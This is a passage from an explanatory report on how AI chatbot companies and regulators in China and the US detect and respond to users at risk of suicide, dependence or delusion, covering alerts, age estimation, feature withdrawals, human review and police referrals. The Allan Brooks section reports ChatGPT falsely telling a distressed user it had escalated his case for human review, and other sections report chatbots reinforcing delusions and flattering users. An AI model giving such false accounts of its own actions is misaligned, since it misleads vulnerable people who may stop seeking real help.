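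The approach of Akpinar and colleagues requires less information about users. They recommend encrypting the results, restricting access, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge a particular user or conversation. A developer could still learn, for example, that a new model encourages attachment twice as often as the old one. Users' privacy isn't fully protected, because a chatbot's replies often repeat what the user has confided ("I'm so sorry that your husband has left"). The approach also can't help a particular person in danger, because it rules out judgments about individuals.

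Companies are also developing ways to detect patterns without keeping readable conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers whose prompts and replies it has promised not to retain. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data stay with the customer, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. Anthropic instead requires 30-day data retention for business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

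OpenAI's design suggests that a company can sometimes detect risk over time without storing a readable history. But the design is meant to catch things like cyberattacks, which are easier to define than dependence. It also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Those are the plans people typically use to talk about their marriages and their loneliness.

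OpenAI has decided to put safety before privacy and freedom for teenagers. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes a system that estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it has to analyse adults' behaviour too. Parents and children who accept this monitoring gain little if it doesn't work. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alert had arrived. It is unclear whether the system missed the risk or detected it but did not notify the parent.

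## What the system does once risk is detected

An application's responses to detected risk range from mild ones, such as adding a helpline number to a reply, to strong ones, such as withdrawing a feature from everyone. Mild responses do little harm if the detector is wrong, but they may not help someone at risk very much. Strong responses can hurt even the people who need protection.

### Hotline messages and break reminders

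When a user shows signs of suicide risk, the system usually at least gives them the number of a crisis line. A classifier can trigger a fixed notice with the number, or the chatbot can include it in its reply. The user can call or can ignore the number and continue the conversation.

A chatbot can easily show a crisis line's number at any scale, but there is little evidence about what people do with it. The Ash study, for example, recorded whether the chatbot offered crisis resources, not whether anyone used them. Withholding the number from a random group would be unethical, but a developer could test two wordings and count how many people press a call button. Crisis lines would also need enough staff to answer. If one in 20 of the estimated 1.8 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning called, the lines would receive 90,000 calls a week. A fixed notice also can't help someone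 who has already called a crisis line and found the call useless.

A break reminder needs only a timer. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, users see a message asking whether this is a good time for a break, and they can choose to keep chatting.

Users can easily avoid the timer without trying to. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a postgraduate student who talked to a companion on ByteDance's Doubao app for more than five hours a day. If she talked without stopping, a reminder every two hours would reach her twice. But some of her chats took place on the way to a café or home from the laboratory, and five separate one-hour sessions would trigger no reminder.

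It is also unclear whether less time means less dependence, since Fang and colleagues' trial didn't control how long people talked.

Some reminders also tell users they are talking to a machine. This may not help much, because many attached users already know it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by teenagers. Some of the writers knew their companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. A user who believes the company is hiding the chatbot's consciousness might even see the reminder as part of the cover-up.

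### Routing to a more careful model

The Decoder reported in 2025 that ChatGPT routed individual sensitive messages to a stricter model, and that users could find out only by asking which model had answered. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the trigger was "sensitive or emotional topics", which is much broader than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's original announcement.

Routing is affordable because few messages need the second model. If 1% of messages go to a model that costs five times as much to run, the average cost per message rises by 4%. Routing also lets a developer improve how the system handles crises without retraining the main model.

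There is less evidence that routing helps users. OpenAI's October 2025 figures don't isolate its effect, because the company had also retrained the main model. Routing also can't help when the detector misses the risk. The man who asks for a note about his dog on Thursday writes nothing openly emotional, so a router that checks only that message would leave him with the ordinary model.

Routing can also affect people who aren't at risk. One user's technical review, cited by The Decoder, found that harmless personal messages often went to the stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. Routing those questions has some justification, since Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model about its true nature moved it away from its assistant character. But users complained that the hidden switching was patronising. Someone who confides in a chatbot and notices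 its manner change may conclude that she said something wrong.

A visible label would address the complaint about secrecy, but it might make a distressed user feel watched. A developer could test the system with and without the label, and test whether the stricter model should handle several messages instead of one. If the original model resumes too soon, the user may get a careful answer about wanting to die and then a cheerful one about dinner.

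### Alerts to parents and other contacts

An alert brings in someone who can visit, telephone or take away a dangerous object. A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, OpenAI may notify a linked parent or guardian in cases of acute distress and, in rare cases, the police. The parent can also set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as memory, but can't read the conversations.

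No alert arrived in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, which is discouraging. A teenager can also avoid the system by using a second account.

False alarms matter more when the system alerts a family than when it shows the user a hotline message. At the 8% precision calculated earlier for a classifier with a second check, more than 11 families would receive a mistaken alert for every one that received a correct alert. Even a correct alert can cause harm. If a boy has written that he wants to die because his father hits him, a message to his father may put him in more danger. Users who learn that the chatbot can contact their families may also stop confiding in it.

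### Estimating who is a minor

Stricter protection for teenagers requires a way to identify them. A service can ask for a birth date, which is easy to fake, or an identity document, which is harder to fake but creates a privacy risk for everyone. When OpenAI announced its system for estimating age from how people use the service, it said it would apply the under-18 settings when in doubt and that adults might have to prove their age. The announcement did not include error rates for the age estimates.

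Namvarpour and colleagues report error rates for a similar but simpler task. They asked a language model to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post was aged 13 to 17. On 1,000 posts, the model identified 74% of those labelled as teenage, and 95.4% of the posts it classified as teenage were correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 86.2%. It therefore classified about 98.4% of the other posts correctly (2 × 86.2 − 74) and about 1.6% wrongly as teenage.

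Suppose a service had 1 billion users, 100 million of them minors, and its age predictor made errors at the same rates:

- It would treat 74 million minors as minors and miss the other 26 million.
- It would wrongly treat 14.4 million of the 900 million adults as minors (900 million × 0.016).

This calculation only illustrates the scale. A company might do better because it has far more information than one post. But the researchers never verified the writers' ages, so these rates measure agreement with age labels that may be wrong.

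A developer that applies teenage settings whenever it is unsure will miss fewer minors but misclassify more adults. Some adults will probably be misclassified more often than others. The researchers' model treated mentions of parents, teachers and exams as evidence of youth, so it might misclassify a 24-year-old who lives at home and is worried about her finals. Misclassified adults lose access to sexual or romantic role-play and some graphic material, and may have to submit identification to get it back, which is a serious request to make of someone who uses the chatbot to discuss an abusive relationship.

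China's national identity system gives companies a better way to check ages than most countries have, but Just Security notes that minors can still register with an adult's identity or phone number.

### Ending a conversation or capping its length

A chatbot can also end the conversation. Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in August 2025 for extreme cases of persistent abuse, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. It directed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Ending the conversation protects a user from further bad replies, but it also leaves a person in crisis alone when they may have told no one else.

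A length cap stops every conversation at the same point, so it needs no detector. Microsoft imposed the best-known one soon after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. In a conversation of about two hours, the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 50 exchanges per day and five per conversation, after which they had to start a new topic. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model.

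The cap on conversation length was a sensible emergency measure because it prevented the gradual drift from intended behaviour that long conversations allow, and Microsoft could apply it to everyone immediately. It restricted users little in a search tool, since Microsoft said most people found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even so, Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges within days, and to 30 by June.

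Five exchanges would be far too few for someone who wants to talk about a divorce. A higher cap would still greatly reduce the number of tokens needed for monitoring. In the earlier example, rereading everything over 1,000 exchanges took about 100 million tokens. Splitting those exchanges into conversations of 30 would reduce this to about 3 million.

Capping conversation length gets its benefit from discarding context, but a detector may need that context unless the application carries a note into the next conversation, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. A cap also can't help when a model behaves badly from the first reply, as Grok did in Nicholls and colleagues' test, or when dependence grows through many short conversations.

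### Withdrawing a feature

A developer that can't control how a feature affects people can remove the feature. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, shortly after Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to minors. Chatbot partners that had been affectionate for months now rejected their users. Marcus wrote at the time, in *Don't Go Breaking My Heart*, that some users were in genuine emotional pain. In March, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

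Marcus concluded that "no known technology can reliably align a chatbot" with someone's emotional needs over time. The episode supports a narrower claim, because Replika's users were distressed by a change the company made to the product, not by model drift in the usual sense. A method that kept the new version perfectly within its bounds would not have prevented that distress.

Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat more gradually. In October 2025, facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced that users under 18 would lose access by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to shorten the limit. They could still use its tools for making stories and videos with characters. Because the restriction was based on age rather than evidence of risk, the company had to work out which users were under 18 instead of which teenagers were in trouble.

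It is hard to say whether such a withdrawal leaves teenagers better off. Some may sleep more and see more of their friends, while others may look for a companion elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues found users who copied old conversations into new accounts, and one who built a replacement platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. Another user thought a recreated character "would not feel like the same companion".

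### China's rules for companion services

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They turn several of these responses into legal duties. The rules cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, workplace assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. The full text, in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, requires the following:

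- **Overdependence:** If a user shows signs of overdependence or addiction, the provider must display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generates the content.
- **Time:** After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time.
- **Distress:** If a user's emotions become extreme, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.
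- **Danger:** If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must step in with help and promptly inform a guardian or emergency contact.
- **Minors:** Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- **Leaving:** When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

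The two-hour reminder applies to everyone. The full text makes it a separate duty from responding to signs of dependence, though some English summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), present it as one such response. The provision on leaving directly addresses the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

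The rules also forbid providers to make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or cause addiction. A provider also may not indulge users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. These rules protect adults as well as children.

The crisis provisions resemble a graduated response: they call for supportive replies to distress and require an outside contact only when danger is clear. They set no accuracy standard for detection, so a provider could satisfy the wording with a system that recognises "I'm going to kill myself tonight" and misses everything less explicit. The final text omits the draft's requirement that a human take over in a crisis.

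### Why the largest apps suspended their agents

Three of China's main chatbot apps responded by removing custom agents, the feature most likely to fall under the rules. These agents let users create a character with its own name, personality and way of speaking. Tencent's Yuanbao removed them on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its remaining agents on 15 July, the same day Doubao planned to remove its custom agents.

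Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that state media confirmed the companies were complying with the new rules. The timing makes that explanation hard to doubt, but it doesn't explain why they closed rather than make changes to meet the rules.

Companion services kept operating under the rules, which suggests that compliance was technically feasible. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that several other chatbots gained users and began requiring identification. Just Security found that smaller apps kept running too. Companies evidently thought they could comply, or at least that regulators would tolerate their attempts.

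Continued operation doesn't show that the safeguards work. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, stated only that the app "may" require age verification. The mode for minors came on only if a user admitted to being a minor, or if the user or a guardian turned it on. Once on, it was strict and left only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. The published accounts give no figures on how often services detect overdependence or whether users who see a warning use the app less.

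Cost is a more plausible explanation, but the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) is too small to account for it, given that the company's app had 345 million monthly users in March. The power to suspend a service matters much more. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed safety assessments, and can remove those that break the rules. If regulators treated Doubao as a companion service because of its agents, ByteDance would be risking the whole assistant to keep one feature.

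Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, which added to the work. Checking each for one minute would take about 133,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 64 people. ByteDance could afford that, but a quick look at an agent's description wouldn't show how it behaves after six months with a lonely user, and an agent created as a tutor can become a confidant.

The rules' wording creates further uncertainty. In the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the rules need clearer definitions and don't settle which companies in the supply chain are responsible. Two weeks after the rules took effect, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported that Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute had called for supporting standards. Companies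 therefore had to decide what counted as sustained emotional interaction before anyone could confirm their interpretation.

The most likely explanation is that the companies could have complied within a general assistant but didn't want to. The rules require a companion service to collect each user's age and an emergency contact. Moving companions to a separate app avoids asking hundreds of millions of people for these details when most of them only want help with tasks such as writing an email. This is an inference, since the companies haven't explained their reasoning, and they may also have had other motives. Sixth Tone reports that companies had already been tightening control of companion services, mainly because of sexually suggestive chats.

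### American rules

American states have mostly regulated suicide risk, sexual content and disclosure, with extra protection for minors. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is the clearest comparison with the Chinese rules.

| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Everyone, after every two hours of continuous use | Known minors, every three hours |
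| Emotional dependence | Providers must not induce it and must warn users who show signs of it | No general duty |
| Suicide risk | Step in and inform a guardian or emergency contact when danger is clear | Maintain a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Safeguards against sexually explicit material |
| Main enforcement | Safety assessments, app-store checks, suspension and fines | Lawsuits after a violation |

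California's approach is easier to apply because a court can check whether a reminder appeared or a protocol existed. But companies can also comply with it more easily without helping anyone. From July 2027, they must report how many crisis referrals they issue each year, though a high number could mean they find many people at risk or show the notice to everyone who mentions feeling sad. Limiting reminders to known minors also gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

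New York's law similarly requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, go further for minors by restricting manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, Just Security reports. Such limits on a chatbot's conduct are easier to test than limits on attachment. Neither law gives adults equivalent protection.

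*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws and attributes the difference to different views of the user. The American laws treat people as capable of choosing their own relationships and intervene mainly to prevent suicide or self-harm. China's approach treats users as vulnerable within such relationships and gives the state a role in protecting them. Just Security favours broader American regulation of dependence but acknowledges that China's approach can push companies into abrupt decisions that hurt users.

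### When intervention hurts the people it protects

The Chinese closures show how much harm an intervention can do. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) includes an Associated Press interview with Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest or tried to upload their chat histories elsewhere. Song Wenxin, who said she wasn't especially attached to AI, had relied on it when she moved to a new city for her first job and knew nobody her own age.

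These are individual accounts, and people who were relieved or indifferent have less reason to speak to a journalist. The accounts also show both the harm of becoming attached to an agent and the harm of losing it. A user surnamed Chen had built a Doubao agent based on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in about eight months, roughly 150 a day. She called this an addiction that made her cling to the past. When the agent disappeared, she was overcome with grief and paid another platform to recreate him.

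Simple arithmetic shows why the strength of a response should depend on the evidence. Suppose a response brings a benefit b to a person at risk and causes a harm c to a person who isn't. If a share p of flags are correct, the response does more good than harm when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose, with invented values, that showing a hotline number has a benefit of 10 when a flag is correct and a harm of 0.5 when it is false. Showing the number is then worthwhile if at least 5% of flags are correct. If alerting a relative has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 20, at least a third must be correct. At the 6% precision in the earlier example of screening for psychosis, only the hotline number would be justified. Any reasonable values would make an alert harder to justify than a phone number.

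The objection that interruption hurts vulnerable people is more serious than an objection about false alarms, because better detection can't fix the problem. If ending a conversation does a suicidal user more harm than good by making them feel abandoned, even a perfect detector can't justify ending it.

A graduated system avoids much of this by starting with the mildest response that might work. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Jiyu describes supportive replies for general risks and alerts to designated contacts in more serious cases. Nguyen and colleagues similarly hold that more intrusive responses need more evidence. The chatbot might first ask the woman who left her choir whether she misses singing with other people, and it shouldn't start by locking her out.

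Gradual escalation can delay help when danger is immediate. Someone who has already chosen a time and a method shouldn't have to go through a gentle question and a break reminder before the strongest help becomes available. The system therefore has to assess severity as well as detect risk, but the detectors described above often flagged danger several messages late. Mild responses can also fail indefinitely if the system never escalates, as when a user dismisses the same reminder every evening for a year.

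Withdrawals can be gradual too, but recent ones have varied widely.

| Service | What it withdrew | Notice | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | Little or none | Keep talking to the companion |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s | About four weeks, with a daily limit | Make stories and videos with characters |
| Qwen, 2026 | Humanlike and user-created agents | About six days | Use the general assistant |
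| Doubao, 2026 | Custom agents | About 12 days | Use the assistant and move characters to Maoxiang until 15 October |

Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that companies should acknowledge users' grief and give them ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend letting users take their data with them and easily reset or end a relationship without pressure from the chatbot.

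For a dependent user, these aims can conflict. Saving the character may soften the loss, but it also makes it easier to resume the same relationship on another app. Doubao's offer didn't fully achieve either aim. Its servers weren't connected to Maoxiang's, and users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move. Chen, who had recreated her former boyfriend, tried both Maoxiang and a paid alternative. Neither felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

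## Human review

Some of these responses depend on a person's judgement. At OpenAI, for example, reviewers help decide whether to alert a teenager's parents or report a threat to the police. People can understand context that a classifier misses, but even at five minutes per conversation, a reviewer can read only 96 in an eight-hour day.

### The jobs people do

Before a model's release, clinicians and annotators write ideal replies and grade the model's attempts. This work suits a large deployment because the developer can reuse each judgement. The clinicians who helped with OpenAI's October 2025 update influenced replies to hundreds of millions of people but couldn't step in when a particular user was in trouble.

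After release, other staff read conversations that software has flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, acts on a breach of policy (which can mean a ban) or escalates it.
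4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

This process is mainly for violence and other breaches of policy, so it does little about dependence or delusion. For example, a reviewer following these steps would have no reason to act if a woman gave up her friends for a chatbot, because she would have broken no rule and threatened nobody.

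OpenAI also does less about suicide than about violence. In August 2025, it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Its 2026 account still describes police referrals only for harm to others. For adults at risk of suicide, OpenAI relies mainly on the chatbot to offer crisis resources, though in April 2026 it was about to let them name a trusted contact.

Anthropic and Character.AI have described their review work in less detail. Anthropic says its staff can't read conversations with Claude by default, but may do so to enforce its usage policy or when a user submits feedback. Character.AI has said it removes user-created characters that break its rules, both on its own initiative and when users report them. Checking a character takes less work than checking everything it has said to users.

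Companies also need people to answer users who report that a chatbot has harmed them. These reports largely avoid the base-rate problem, because the user says what is wrong. But they tend to come late, and someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to complain about it.

### How many reviewers it would take

If OpenAI checked each of its 1.2 billion weekly users once a week for signs of psychosis or mania, and a person spent five minutes reviewing every flag, the company would need about 26,600 full-time reviewers for this one category of risk. This estimate assumes, as before, that 0.07% of users show such signs and that the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

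- 840,000 users show real signs, and the classifier flags 756,000 of them.
- It also flags about 12 million of the other users, for a total of about 12.7 million flags.
- At five minutes each, reading them takes about 1.06 million hours a week.
- At 40 hours a week each, that is the work of about 26,600 people.

Reading only the 756,000 correct flags would take about 1,600 people, but nobody knows which flags are correct until someone has read them.

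A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more people. The combinations of recall and false-positive rate below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Flags a week | Reviewers needed | People with real signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 12.7 million | 26,600 | 84,000 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 1.8 million | 3,700 | 252,000 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 460,000 | 950 | 504,000 |

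A better classifier, or a second automated check, improves the trade-off itself. The pass-gate that Areias and colleagues tested removed 84% of false alarms and only about 1% of correct flags. If it did equally well here, the number of reviewers needed in the first row would fall from 26,600 to about 5,600. That is still a large workforce, but a company of OpenAI's size could conceivably employ it.

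But five minutes may be far too short to review a long conversation. Allan Brooks's million-word transcript would take about 69 hours to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer would have to rely on extracts or an automatic summary, and could miss whatever the software left out.

### The Allan Brooks case

Brooks's experience in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to reach a human reviewer. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks went without food and sleep to keep talking to ChatGPT while it was reinforcing his delusion. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually helped him see that he had been misled.

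Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. Adler writes that ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation immediately for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually added another. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

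ChatGPT had no basis for these claims. It couldn't request a human review or access information about automatic flags, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. The claims were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, briefly wondered whether the company had added the feature. Such promises are dangerous because a person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler suggests giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly, which would cost little at any scale.

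Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering his full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make things up, with advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He sent more evidence, including files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had engaged with it.

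Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support staff aren't trained to help people in crisis. But this failure was much easier to prevent than a missed flag among 12 million, because Brooks had identified himself, explained the harm and supplied the evidence. A simple classifier for support messages could have sent his to a specialist.

After the episode, Adler ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 alongside their research on emotional use of ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. These results don't show that OpenAI's live systems flagged the conversation in May, or that a reviewer saw a flag and ignored it.

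### Flags in court

Lawsuits now raise the question of whether a company acted on its own flags. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They say 181 of those messages had confidence scores above 50% and 23 had scores above 90%, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or notified his parents.

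In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. The flag counts are the family's allegations, not court findings.

Both accounts of the messages could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly offer a crisis line while flags accumulate. The dispute is partly about whether repeated flags should trigger human review. Because a single flag is weak evidence and hundreds from the same user are much stronger, a company could have reviewers start with the users who have the most high-confidence flags. This would take far fewer people than reviewing every flag.

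Many other cases have followed. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, February 2026) noted that a Florida mother had recently settled her suit against Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide. In June, another mother sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026).

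On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, many of which echo earlier claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Private plaintiffs brought five more suits around the same time, including a proposed class action.

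Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits of its own. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The group expects all three to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

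If Habib's family is right about how the conversations began, reviewing his messages might have helped little, because the trouble started with the chatbot's messages. A reviewer would have needed to see a philosophical discussion as dangerous for a 15-year-old boy before Habib wrote anything alarming.

Lawsuits may also give companies mixed incentives about human review. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is harder to make once an employee has read the conversation. A cautious company might respond in ways that wouldn't be good for users, either by reviewing less or by reporting almost everything it reviews.

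### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Israel National News. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson that cites the same reporting. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

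OpenAI banned the user but didn't contact the police. At the time, its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, 2026). On 10 February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people at her home and a local school, and then herself.

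Detection and review worked in that a worrying account reached people who took it seriously. If there was a failure, it was in the rule for referral or in how OpenAI applied it. It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The local police already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's information might have persuaded them to do more, or they might have taken no further action.

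O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's new approach in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The looser rules may therefore have existed before the shooting, but they would affect older cases only if someone reviewed those cases again. Solomon later said that OpenAI would recheck cases it had already flagged. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI didn't specifically confirm this.

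The ban had limited effect. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police named her. A company that bans a dangerous user without making a referral can end up knowing less about that person than before, while no one else is alerted to the danger.

OpenAI has since reported other users. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to own several guns, but his lawyer later said he had none.

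A Brazilian case is harder to assess. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies are missing, investigators can't tell whether he raised the idea of violence himself or was answering the chatbot.

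OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week, and that they are helping to disrupt violent plots. That is few enough for experts to examine each one carefully. But Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for any earlier quarter. So we can't tell how many referrals were mistaken, or how much the looser criteria increased the total.

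OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including referral counts by country. Even a count of arrests would be a poor measure of the referrals' accuracy, since police may arrest someone harmless, or calm someone dangerous without an arrest.

### A human in the conversation

China's December 2025 draft rules for humanlike AI would have required a much more direct form of human review, in which a person took over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan call this requirement "striking and logistically complicated".

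Takeovers need more staff than reviewing flags, because a person must be available immediately and stay for the whole conversation. Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users, 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, and each takeover lasts half an hour. The service would need about 1,900 full-time staff for the real cases alone, and more to cover false alarms and busy nights, when a user can't wait for someone to become free.

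The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that having another person suddenly join the conversation could make things worse for someone who thought it was private. This objection would apply even with unlimited staff. A user who confided in a chatbot because they couldn't bear to tell a person may close the app when a person answers.

The final Measures dropped the requirement for a person to take over the conversation and rely instead on the provider to step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins note that providers must still employ content-management staff in proportion to the type and size of the service, but the rules don't require those staff to join conversations. The change makes the rule much cheaper to follow, but it shifts responsibility for handling the crisis from trained staff to the guardian or contact, who may know the user well but not know what to say.

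A chatbot could meet Daum's objection by asking users whether they want to talk to a person and connecting them only if they agree. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Such a service would still need enough professionals, and it couldn't help users who declined.

### Disagreement, strain and languages

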